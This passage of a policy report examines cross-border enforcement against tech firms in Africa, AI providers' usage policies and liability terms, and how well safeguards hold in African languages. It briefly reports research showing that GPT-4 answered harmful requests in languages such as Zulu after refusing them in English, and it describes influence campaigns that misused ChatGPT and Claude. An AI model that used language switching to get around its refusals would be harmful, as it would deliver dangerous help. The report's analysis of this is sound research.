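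Critics were less impressed. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data-protection lawyer, pointed out that the law already required lawful processing, impact assessments and safeguards for transfers. He saw no strong evidence that Meta now treated Nigerians' data differently. Tracy Keshi, of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Nigeria, warned that other large companies might learn to negotiate their way out of penalties, but she saw some value in the NDPC getting a major platform to negotiate at all.

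The critics are right about the text, because the NDPC replaced specific orders, which an inspector could have checked, with duties that Meta already had. The NDPC's enforcement policy does not fully explain this choice. According to TechCabal, it normally charges cooperative companies a remediation fee, monitors them for six months, and saves heavy fines for those that resist. Meta resisted in court for most of a year and paid no fee.

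Still, the NDPC might have lost in court if it had not settled. A defeat on fair-hearing grounds could have overturned all eight orders and encouraged other companies to challenge its investigations. Even allowing for that risk, the settlement terms look weak, because the judge had already refused to suspend the orders.

In June 2026 the NDPC launched the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection, a two-year programme of research, training for data protection officers and public awareness. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) quotes the NDPC describing the programme as a commitment Meta made in the settlement. The journalists' account of the terms mentions no such programme, although Meta did offer unspecified "remedial considerations". The launch announcement gave no budget, so the programme is hard to compare with the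 $32.8 million it partly replaced.

The programme could do some good, since many Nigerian organisations don't understand their duties. But Meta, a company the NDPC supervises, is paying to train people who check compliance. The NDPC insists that nothing in the settlement limits its independent powers. It could support that claim by publishing what Meta contributes and who chooses the trainers.

### Three court rulings in 2026

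In October 2024, Nigeria's advertising regulator, ARCON, demanded ₦60 billion from Facebook's Nigerian subsidiary for showing adverts without prior approval. The Federal High Court in Lagos struck the penalty down on 18 June 2026 (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*, 2026). The judge held that ARCON could not fine a company for an alleged crime without first obtaining a conviction, and that it had denied Facebook Nigeria a fair hearing (Soyele, *Court Declares ARCON's N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal*, 2026).

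That ruling makes the NDPC's decision to settle easier to understand, since Meta had made a similar complaint about fair hearing in the NDPC case. The two cases differ, though, because the data-protection law expressly lets the NDPC charge remedial fees. Three Nigerian regulators had demanded a total of about $290 million from Meta's companies, but by the summer of 2026 about $70 million of those demands no longer stood.

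Meta's users then won something in court that the NDPC had given up. A privacy group and five individuals sued the company in Lagos over behavioural advertising, and the state's High Court ruled in their favour on 25 September. The judge rejected Meta's argument that its contract with users made the profiling necessary, and found that Meta had also transferred their data abroad without authorisation. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court gave Meta eight weeks to file a sworn statement showing that its data processing in Nigeria complied with the law.

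The applicants asked for $200 million and won $100,000, or 0.05% of their claim. Yet the case took only 254 days from filing to judgment, and its order on compliance is firmer than anything in the NDPC's settlement. The settlement could not stop users from suing because they were not parties to it. The court also found a breach of the statutory "duty of care". That finding could interest lawyers with an AI case, although this one concerned advertising and Meta can still appeal.

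Private claims cannot reliably replace a regulator. Within days of the Lagos judgment, Premium Times' *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo* (2026) reported that another court had rejected a claim against Meta for lack of evidence.

### One privacy policy in three countries

WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy, which led to Nigeria's $220 million fine, also caused the company trouble with regulators in South Africa and India. The policy was much the same in each country, so comparing the results can help show how the authorities and markets differ.

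South Africa's Information Regulator issued an enforcement notice against WhatsApp in September 2024, after an investigation of more than three years. The regulator argued that WhatsApp should give South Africans the same privacy terms as Europeans because the two legal systems were similar. WhatsApp had 60 days to comply or risk a fine of up to 10 million rand (about $550,000), but it went to court instead. The parties settled in November 2025, according to Launch Base Africa's *Brinkmanship and Secrecy* (2025). WhatsApp agreed to give users clearer information, and people who decline the new terms can keep using the service with some features limited. The full details of the settlement remain undisclosed.

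Launch Base Africa calls the outcome a precedent against "take it or leave it" policies. That seems too strong, because the court adopted an agreement without deciding what South African law requires. Another company could settle on different terms or argue the point afresh.

India's competition authority fined Meta about $25 million over the policy in November 2024. Meta appealed but deposited the penalty while the case continued. In February 2026, according to the Indian law firm Fox Mandal (2026), Meta stopped asking the Supreme Court of India (2026) to suspend an appeal tribunal's directions on user choice and transparency, and undertook to follow them by 16 March. The main appeals were still pending, so India might still have to return the money. Even so, India had secured a deposit and a compliance date within about 16 months.

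India is WhatsApp's largest market, which probably gave Meta more reason to cooperate. India also demanded about a ninth of what Nigeria's consumer regulator did. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of market size from those of a smaller fine and a different court system. Nigeria's experience suggests that a large fine can make a case harder to finish, because the company has more to gain from each year of delay.

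### Worldcoin, Google and Glovo

Kenya stopped Worldcoin much faster. The cryptocurrency project, developed by a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scanned people's irises to confirm that each user was a different person. It gave Kenyans tokens worth roughly 7,000 shillings for signing up. In May 2023, the data commissioner told the company to stop collecting data, but it didn't. About 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by that August, when the government suspended the project's operations.

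In May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin's developer had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and that offering cryptocurrency had undermined people's consent. It ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision. The suspension worked because Worldcoin needed staff, scanning devices and queues of people in Kenya, so officials could see whether the scanning had stopped. They would find it much harder to tell whether a model hosted in Ireland had changed.

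Uganda took a more modest approach with Google and imposed no fine. In July 2025 its Personal Data Protection Office ruled on a complaint from four citizens and gave the company 30 days to register and to document how it protected data leaving the country. Google had argued that companies based abroad did not have to register. Registration wouldn't make search results or AI answers safer, but it would give Ugandans an official contact for complaints.

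Morocco's competition authority obtained the most specific changes. Glovo, a food-delivery company owned by the German group Delivery Hero, was accused of locking restaurants into exclusive contracts and ranking them by unclear criteria. Investigators raided its Casablanca offices in late 2024. Under a settlement in July 2025, Glovo ended exclusivity, capped its commissions at 30%, agreed to publish its ranking criteria and promised couriers an extra 31 million dirhams a year (about $3.1 million). The authority monitors compliance. It has not disclosed the financial penalty.

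The Glovo case is relevant to AI because a foreign group controls the company's ranking algorithm. The authority could require Glovo to publish the ranking criteria and then ask restaurants whether their contracts had changed, without understanding every detail of the software.

### Fines on schools, lenders and banks

Kenya's data commissioner has mostly acted against organisations with an address in the country. In September 2023 the office fined Roma School 4.55 million shillings for posting pupils' photographs without parental consent, the digital lender Mulla Pride 2.98 million for misusing contact details, and the Casa Vera Lounge 1.85 million for publishing a customer's picture. The office's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) highlights an earlier penalty against Oppo Kenya, the local arm of a Chinese phone maker. The law limits each administrative fine to five million shillings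 or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*, so even a company the size of Google would pay at most about $39,000 per fine.

*Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches* (Olage, 2026) reports that the commissioner ordered over 30 million shillings (about $230,000) in compensation to individuals in 2025, in cases involving banks, credit firms, hotels and schools. *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (Capital Business, 2026) reports that the office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders between the law taking effect and January 2026. The orders equal about 2% of complaints, but this is not a success rate, because some complaints fall outside the law and others can be resolved informally.

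The office counts 84 cases as resolved through alternative dispute resolution. Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*, doubts that her own complaint against a lender belongs in that category, although the office used it as an example. She also describes a customer of SBM Bank Kenya who asked the bank to stop using his data and kept receiving messages. Disputes like his are small, but customers can prove them with the messages on their phones, which helps explain why these complaints succeed.

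South Africa's regulator has penalised its own government, which, unlike a foreign company, cannot threaten to leave the country. In July 2023 the regulator fined the justice department five million rand because the department had let security software licences lapse before a cyberattack and then ignored an order to correct the problem.

Nigeria's data regulator, the NDPC, fined the pay-television company MultiChoice Nigeria ₦766.2 million in July 2025 over intrusive data practices. BusinessDay reports that 246 completed investigations had produced 11 enforcement actions. By mid-2026 the NDPC was also investigating data breaches at the payments company Remita and at Sterling Bank, according to ITEdgeNews' *NDPC in Q2 2026* (2026). The consumer regulator regained its power over digital lenders in July, when a court dismissed an industry association's challenge to the regulator's lending rules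 (allAfrica's *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market* (2026)).

### Staff, budgets and workload

Kenya's data commissioner had a budget of 860.3 million shillings, about $6.7 million, in the year to June 2025. The annual report that accompanies the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* records 46 audits and inspections, 76 reviewed impact assessments and 6,965 registrations. At that pace, inspecting just the organisations that registered that year would take about 150 years. The commissioner spent almost all of the budget but complained that the Treasury had released money late.

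The office has since launched a plan for 2025 to 2029 that would cost 12.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That averages about 2.5 billion shillings a year, nearly three times its recent annual budget. The extra money depends on future budgets because the plan itself does not appropriate it.

For comparison, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025. It leads EU supervision of many American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, and it fined TikTok €530 million that year. But more staff do not guarantee quick payment. A court must confirm Irish fines before the state can collect them, and appeals can take years, so Nigeria's unpaid $220 million fine is less unusual than it looks.

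Nigeria's regulator reported 146 investigations in 2025, down from 213 the year before. It received 3,327 annual compliance audits in the 2024–25 cycle, down from 4,691. More than 38,000 organisations were on its register, though not all of them have to file. Of the 2,224 audits broken down by sector, 897 came from finance, 385 from technology and 178 from health.

The NDPC's "compliance revenue" grew from ₦94 million in 2022 to ₦4.99 billion (roughly $3.3 million) in 2025. ITEdgeNews describes this revenue as a mixture of fees, registrations and penalties, so it is a poor measure of fines. Meta's remedial fee under the settlement would have been about ten times everything the NDPC collected in 2025.

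### Does enforcement fall on whoever is within reach?

The Kenyan fines seem to support this claim. A school in Nairobi had to heed the commissioner, while Worldcoin ignored a first instruction to stop. But one would expect even an impartial regulator to have a long list of local cases, because most organisations on the register are local and people complain more readily about a lender that rings their relatives than about a data centre abroad. Testing for bias would require knowing how many complaints concerned foreign companies and how they ended.

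Nigeria's regulators were clearly willing to take on a foreign company. They aimed their largest penalties at Meta, and the $220 million fine is more than 400 times what the NDPC demanded from MultiChoice. Enforcement against foreign and local companies differs after the penalty, when the company appeals, negotiates or threatens to leave.

A company's nationality is also a poor measure of whether a regulator can reach it. MultiChoice Nigeria, Oppo Kenya, SBM Bank Kenya and Glovo all belonged to foreign groups, but they had offices, staff or customers' payments in the country where they broke the rules. Glovo changed its contracts after a raid on its premises. Facebook Nigeria was a local company but still defeated the advertising regulator. Being able to reach a company seems to help when the regulator also has the legal power it is trying to use.

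Authorities open cases against both local and foreign companies, but they seem to get specific changes more often where the business depends on people and property in the country. The evidence for this is thin. Five of the twelve rows in the table involve Meta's dealings in Nigeria, where one settlement may have influenced the next. The table also leaves out companies that quietly complied after a letter and complaints on which authorities never opened a case. Including those companies would make enforcement look more effective, while including those complaints would make it look less effective.

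Meta also differs from most AI providers because it sells advertising aimed at Nigerians and has tens of millions of users there. A company that sells model access to a few dozen Kenyan organisations has less to lose by leaving, but it also has less reason to spend years in court. The Nigerian cases do not show which of these differences would matter more.

### Why cases against foreign companies fail

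None of the cases in the table failed for lack of territorial jurisdiction. Meta told the Lagos court that it was a Delaware company based in California and had not advertised an office at the address the applicants gave, but it lost. The advertising regulator's case failed because of a gap in its own statute and an unfair procedure. Both problems are relatively easy to prevent if a regulator checks its powers and gives the company a proper hearing before announcing a figure.

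Proof is harder to obtain. The Imo suit failed for lack of evidence, whereas the exhibits in the Lagos case included Meta's terms, privacy policy and registration pages, which showed much of what the company did with users' data. The injured woman could not rely on public documents in the same way, because no published policy would show how often a model misses pre-eclampsia in Swahili. Even after winning, a regulator needs evidence to confirm that anything changed. Keshi notes that without outside audits or disclosures from the NDPC, Nigerians cannot tell what Meta now does with data it sends abroad.

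Collecting the money is a separate difficulty, and a small award of damages may be easier to enforce abroad than a large fine. California's courts can recognise many foreign judgments for money, but the law that lets them do so excludes fines and other penalties. Nigeria's consumer regulator therefore could not simply take its $220 million order to a court near Meta's headquarters. The Lagos applicants might be able to take their $100,000 damages award there if it survives an appeal, although legal costs could consume much of it. For the woman near Kisumu, a compensation order could be worth more than a larger fine that Kenya never collects.

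The political consequences of winning can also hold a government back. When Meta threatened to leave Nigeria, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and African digital-rights organisations urged it to obey the tribunal, but they also warned in ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) that a withdrawal would be a direct attack on millions of people's freedom of expression. Regulators also cannot count on support from the rest of the government. After the advertising regulator lost in court, one of the president's aides publicly defended the judgment, according to allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026).

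An AI provider could eventually have the same kind of hold over a country. Few ministers would change course to save the hypothetical messaging service. But if hospitals, banks and tax offices all came to depend on the same foreign model, a government that imposed a fine large enough to worry the provider would have to worry about losing the model.

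## What do providers' usage policies demand, and how are they enforced across borders?

A provider's *usage policy* is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may do with its model and under what conditions. Its business terms settle who pays when something goes wrong. For many African AI services, these are the most detailed safety rules that apply, though no African legislature helped write them. The provider can cut off a customer in Nairobi or Abuja within minutes, because the customer agreed to this when it signed up, whereas a regulator there may spend years trying to make a foreign company obey an order.

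Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Business terms change less often. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, and OpenAI replaced its May 2025 services agreement on 1 January 2026. The clauses described here come from the May 2025 agreement. According to ConductAtlas, the newer version keeps the liability cap, compulsory arbitration and much the same grounds for suspension.

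Google's rules are spread over several documents, including its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The Gemini API lets other companies' software send requests to Google's hosted models. Customers who buy the same models through Google Cloud sign separate terms. The table compares Google's rules with the licence for R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is released under the MIT licence, a few paragraphs of standard text that programmers have used for decades to give software away.

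| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documents | November 2026 (usage); June 2025 (business) | November 2026 (usage); May 2025 (business, since replaced) | December 2024 (usage); April 2025 (Gemini API); November 2021 (general API terms) | January 2025 |
| Banned uses | Weapons, hacking, surveillance, predatory lending and others | Weapons, hacking, political campaigning, gambling and others | Violent extremism, self-harm, illegal activity and others | None |
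| Health advice | Qualified person reviews it first; patient knows AI was involved | "Appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional | Forbidden | No condition |
| Legal and financial advice | As for health; also covers credit and insurance decisions | As for health; human review of high-stakes actions | Human supervision of decisions that seriously affect people's rights | No condition |
| Left to the deployer | Checking outputs, warning users, all activity on its account | Checking outputs, all activity on its account | Choosing safety settings and fact-checking tools | Everything |
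| Kenya supported? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No country list |
| Law and forum for a Kenyan customer | California; arbitration in San Francisco | California; arbitration, by video if suitable | California; courts in Santa Clara County | None named |
| Most the provider owes | Fees from the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence and a few other cases | Fees from the past 6 months | Nothing |
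| Outsiders' claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None in the general API terms | None |
| Outsiders' claims the deployer covers | Its inputs; breaches of the usage policy | Its application, its content, breaches of the agreement | Its misuse and its content | None |
| Notice of suspension | "Reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts", or none in urgent cases | None promised | Cannot suspend |
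| Notice that a model will retire | At least 60 days | By email, in advance | Published shutdown dates | Copies keep working |

### What the non-profit has promised

The Nairobi messaging service sends about 1,400 replies a day that no nurse has read. If it used an Anthropic model, some of those replies would break Anthropic's usage policy. The policy requires a qualified person with authority to change the text to review any reply that interprets someone's symptoms before it goes out. This plainly covers a reply about the headache and blurred vision of the woman near Kisumu, but a general explanation of pre-eclampsia can go out unread. Reviewing only the replies about symptoms could still take the nurses several hours a day.

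The same policy covers decisions about who gets care first, including how the service sorts messages. If the model decides that a message doesn't need a nurse, a qualified person is supposed to check that decision, which removes most of the benefit of sorting. The non-profit could reduce this work by using a fixed rule that passes on every message containing the word for "headache". Such a rule is exempt because it involves no judgment by the model. The non-profit could also argue that sending a woman to a nurse is a decision wholly in her favour, which in some health cases needs no prior review. Neither exemption covers a message that the model misreads and answers by itself.

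OpenAI's rule is looser. A tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence must have "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but OpenAI does not specify whether the professional must read each reply or could write the protocol and check a sample. Which advice requires a licence also depends on local law, so the rule could cover a reply in one country but not in another. A separate clause bans automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. This is a statement of purpose, not a ban, but OpenAI would probably rely on it if the non-profit complained about a missed diagnosis.

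The non-profit couldn't launch its service on the Gemini API, because Google forbids customers to use it in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. A 2026 summary by ConductAtlas still lists medical use as off limits. PROMPTS runs on Gemma, which has different terms.

Private rules can be stricter than local law. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets a lender refuse a loan automatically if it tells the applicant and reconsiders when she asks. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation of its model, Claude, before the lender acts on it. Its exemption for favourable decisions covers insurance payments, benefits and health services but not credit, so even an approval needs review. A Nairobi lending app that used Claude to decide thousands of small loans a day would have to hire enough qualified people to review every decision or break its contract.

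Some of the promises are hard for a poor patient to benefit from. The non-profit must tell the women that they are dealing with an AI, and its business terms with Anthropic also require it to warn them not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. A woman with a basic phone who lives hours from a clinic has few ways to check. Other clauses assume an American customer. OpenAI bars customers from sending it protected health information without a special addendum, but it defines that information by reference to HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, so the ban probably doesn't cover messages from Kenyan patients to a Kenyan charity.

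The non-profit has also accepted limits on how it can reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Suppose it wants to train an open-weight model on two years of answers. It may use the answers its nurses wrote, but the November 2026 policy forbids using answers drafted by OpenAI's model to train a model intended as a substitute. The ban also covers having OpenAI's model score or select the training examples. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to train an AI model on its outputs. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement did allow customers to train a classifier, such as one that spots danger signs, as long as they did not share it.

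### What it could claim if the model fails

Suppose the woman gets an answer from the model that her symptoms are normal, then has a seizure, and a Kenyan court orders the non-profit to pay $500,000. At half a cent per request, the non-profit would pay $3,650 a year in fees for 2,000 questions a day. Under the ordinary cap, it could recover at most that amount from either Anthropic or OpenAI, which is 0.7% of the award.

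The non-profit would struggle to get even that, because it would first have to identify a promise that the provider broke. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and expressly does not warrant that outputs are accurate. OpenAI promised more in its 2025 agreement, which said the service would match its documentation in all material respects, but documentation seldom guarantees correct obstetric advice in Swahili. Both companies also exclude indirect losses.

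The Kenyan non-profit would bring its claim under Californian law. Anthropic's terms send the dispute to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, who hears it in English, and the fees could easily exceed the $3,650 at stake. OpenAI's agreement lets the arbitrator work by telephone, video or written submissions, which would make a claim much easier for a non-profit in Nairobi. Anthropic's terms would give a clinic in Paris Irish law and a hearing in Dublin, but they don't offer this to the Kenyan non-profit, even though the model it uses runs on servers in Ireland.

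The non-profit is more likely to owe the provider money than the reverse. In each contract the customer gives an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the provider's costs if an outsider sues it. If the injured woman sued OpenAI, the non-profit would have to pay for any claim "related to" its application, even if it had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to breaches of the usage policy. The woman's text message is an input, so Anthropic could argue that her claim qualifies, though the clause excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or breach of law or contract. The provider's liability to the non-profit is capped at $3,650, but the cap does not apply to these indemnities, so the non-profit's liability to the provider has no limit. The non-profit could not pay much of a large claim, because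 it has only $30,000 in the bank.

In return, the providers indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims. If a newspaper sued the non-profit because a reply copied its article, the provider would normally defend the case, but it makes no such promise if a reply injures a patient.

The woman signed neither contract, so the cap should not limit her own claim against the provider. But the OpenAI agreement expressly denies rights to anyone outside it, so she could not sue OpenAI for failing to enforce its own rule on medical advice. She would need a claim in negligence or under another law. A Kenyan court might still treat the usage policy as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done. That would help her against the non-profit if it had skipped the required review, and would help the provider argue that the non-profit was at fault.

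Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to their users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed for the article, argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. Her argument is fair for someone who opens ChatGPT at home, but weaker for a patient whose clinic gave her the chatbot's number to text.

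Liability caps are common in software contracts and help keep prices low. A company that accepted unlimited medical liability for a customer paying $3,650 a year would probably raise its price or refuse health customers, as Google already does for the Gemini API. But this cap depends on how much the customer spends, not on how much harm the model does, so two hospitals could suffer the same injury from the same fault and have claims that differ a hundredfold. Ordinary carelessness by the provider does not raise the cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's terms contain no such exception.

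### How a deployer can lose access

A provider's usage policy matters only if the provider supports the user's country. Kenya is on all three providers' lists of supported countries, but lists change and companies enforce them. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic to its developer services from places it did not support, including China. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever the companies operated. Under that rule, a Kenyan lender could lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought 51% of its shares, even if Kenya remained on the list.

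Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the usage policy. It will try to give written notice, but it is not liable for losses the suspension causes. If the messaging service lost access for a day, about 1,400 questions would have to wait for a nurse or go unanswered.

Anthropic may suspend service if supplying the customer "would result in a material increase in the cost" of providing it, which affects what a regulator can demand. If Kenya required every foreign provider to pay for a $60,000 set of Swahili tests, the clause would arguably let Anthropic stop serving Kenyan deployers without breaking its contracts. A threat to withdraw would be easier to believe because those customers had already agreed to the clause.

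Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protected customers more, since it generally allowed either side to terminate early only for the other's insolvency or uncorrected serious breach. It also required OpenAI to keep an emergency suspension as narrow as reasonably possible and to restore access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem.

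OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that the company also regularly retires older models and warns active customers by email. Most software only needs an update when this happens, but a maternity service has to repeat its Swahili tests on the replacement, which may handle danger signs differently. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, which is not long for a charity to recruit clinicians and mark several thousand answers.

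### From an automated flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with software that scans the model's inputs and outputs. If someone texts the Nairobi number 50 times asking how to make a nerve agent, the provider's filters may block the replies immediately. Anthropic notes that such a block does not by itself mean anyone has broken the policy.

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scanning of Gemini API traffic, with manual checks on projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Investigators may compare the traffic with other accounts or ask the customer to explain it. Anthropic requires customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the model. Kenya's data commissioner has a similar power on paper, but a provider can enforce its requests by cutting off the service.

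The penalty depends on who is at fault. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the non-profit to block an offending user, and could block the user itself if the non-profit was slow. If the non-profit was at fault, Anthropic could warn it, slow its traffic, or suspend or close its account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, but OpenAI decides the appeal.

The last step a provider can take is to report to the authorities. OpenAI sends apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to police in other countries. Anthropic also promises to report such material, along with cases where a child may be in imminent danger. Neither company promises in its policy to tell a health ministry that a model has been giving dangerous advice in its country.

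A provider that sent every suspicious political post to the local police could help a government prosecute its critics. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts 282 laws and policies on online misinformation in force worldwide, and finds that criminal penalties and official judgments of what is true are among the most common approaches.

The published totals are large but show little about enforcement in any one country. Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. About one appeal in 30 succeeded, but that doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because spammers who open thousands of accounts rarely appeal and honest users may give up. OpenAI reported 75,027 referrals to the American clearing house in the first half of 2025. Between early 2024 and October 2025, it also reported on more than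 40 networks of abusive accounts. None of these totals is broken down by country, so a Kenyan official can't tell how many of the banned accounts were Kenyan or whether Kenyan customers win their appeals.

This kind of monitoring works best on offences that appear in the text, such as requests for malware, which look much the same whoever sends them. The provider sees only the messages that enter and leave the model, so it can't tell whether a nurse in Nairobi read a reply before it went out. The rule that would protect the pregnant woman most is therefore among the hardest for the provider to check. The provider could ask the non-profit for review records if it had some reason to.

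According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval before launch. It dropped the wait in October 2022 and, two weeks later, the requirement to register, replacing them with monitoring. Reviewing every application would hardly be feasible now. Registering only health and credit services would be a smaller task, and the provider would at least know which customers ought to have a nurse or a loan officer in the loop.

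### Cases that crossed borders

Providers' threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped, are the best public record of this enforcement. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

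A national regulator would have struggled to uncover either campaign. Authorities in the country that hosted the research centre could see an office with real employees, and an editor could see a plausible article from a freelance writer. OpenAI could see the operators asking for the forgeries, but it could act only against their accounts. A ban does not close a research centre, retract an article or stop the operators from moving to another model.

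These reports also include African cases. In *Influence and cyber operations: an update* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that in July 2024 it banned accounts in Rwanda that were writing comments about the country's election to be posted on X. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes a covert campaign aimed at Ghana's presidential election. Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) covers a commercial operation that ran more than 100 social media accounts for several clients, using Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment. One of its campaigns promoted development projects and political figures in Kenya.

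These cases show that American companies at least sometimes act against misuse in small markets. But Anthropic did not name the clients behind the accounts, so Kenyan voters learned that someone had been manipulating their politics without learning who. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and all five described here concern influence campaigns, not bad advice to patients.

### Can a company's rules stand in for a regulator?

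The strongest arguments for relying on providers are their speed and reach. Nigeria's consumer regulator has spent more than five years on one case against WhatsApp, while a provider can stop an abusive account the same day. A provider can also apply the same rule in South Sudan as in Ireland. For a deployer whose whole service depends on the model, the threat of losing access is a stronger incentive to obey than a fine that may never be imposed.

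A provider enforces its policy according to its own priorities. OpenAI's November 2026 policy has several detailed paragraphs on customers who might train rival models and a couple of sentences on unlicensed advice. Limits on such training can serve safety, as OpenAI argues, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. They also protect OpenAI's business, and a company with limited staff will probably look hardest for the breaches that most harm its business.

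Governments can get different rules from the published ones. Anthropic bans the use of its models to track people without their consent, but it may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve policing and national security uses case by case. These exceptions may be sensible, and both companies attach conditions, but a journalist in Kampala who suspected the police of using an American model to follow her could not tell from the published policy whether that use was permitted.

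Staff and filters in another country can also misread messages. A 16-year-old might text the maternity service about sex and bleeding. A nurse in Kisumu would find her message ordinary, but it combines a minor with sexual content, which every provider's filters look for. If a few dozen such messages led to a suspension, the non-profit would have to explain Kenyan teenage pregnancy to a reviewer abroad while its patients waited. No provider publishes how often such mistakes happen in African services.

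The people the rules protect have almost no part in enforcing them. The woman near Kisumu could email Anthropic's safety team to report a harmful reply if she knew the model was Anthropic's, but the policy does not require the deployer to name the company or the model. It also does not guarantee her an answer or a decision. A customer who loses access at least has a contract and can appeal.

Usage policies can also obstruct outside testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without permission. Both have a good reason, since an attacker can always claim to be a tester. OpenAI permits evaluation and benchmarking within its rules, so the non-profit could presumably test whether the model understands Swahili questions about swelling. A university or regulator that used an ordinary account to try to get dangerous advice from the model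 would have a weaker case that the rules allow this, and could lose the account before it finished.

Nearly all of this enforcement disappears when the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines. DeepSeek's licence for R1 sets no conditions on use, but some open models do come with rules. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a family of downloadable medical models and any versions that others adapt from them. It bans illegal and dangerous activities, much as Google's rules for hosted models do, but Google cannot scan the traffic or close the user's account. If a clinic in Tanzania misused an adapted copy, Google would have to hear about it from someone else and then enforce the licence through the courts, where it would face many of the same difficulties as an African regulator acting against a foreign provider.

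## Do foreign models' safeguards hold in local languages and services?

A usage policy can forbid a dangerous reply, but whether the model writes one depends on its training and the filters around it. Providers do much of this work in English. The woman near Kisumu writes in Swahili, perhaps mixed with Dholuo and English, so a safeguard that works well in English may not work on her message.

The model can fail her in three ways. It may give a harmful answer, such as helping an abusive partner find out where she is staying. It may refuse a safe question, such as which painkillers to avoid in pregnancy, because the words resemble a question about overdoses. Or it may answer a reasonable question with advice that is wrong or doesn't suit the place, such as telling her to call 911. A provider can reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more often, but the model will then usually refuse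 more safe questions too, and its knowledge of obstetrics won't improve. A good test result on one of these failures is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Why English safety training carries over only partly

A model first learns language from an enormous amount of text. It is later trained to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests and suitable replies. If most of those examples are in English, refusals in Swahili depend on how well the training carries over. It can carry over when the model's internal representation of a Swahili request is close to that of the same request in English, but the two tend to be further apart for languages with less training text. The separate filters that many providers run can have the same weakness, and so can the provider's testing if none of the testers reads Swahili.

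Test results in Swahili may not apply to Hausa or Amharic. Amharic has its own script, which many models break into more fragments per word, and providers usually charge by the fragment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same amount of useful output. Testing in those languages costs more for the same reason.

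In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered many harmful requests in languages such as Zulu after refusing them in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so more recent tests are a better guide.

### Swahili in the safety institutes' joint tests

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and Kenya's is the only African member of their international network. Two of the network's joint exercises included Swahili.

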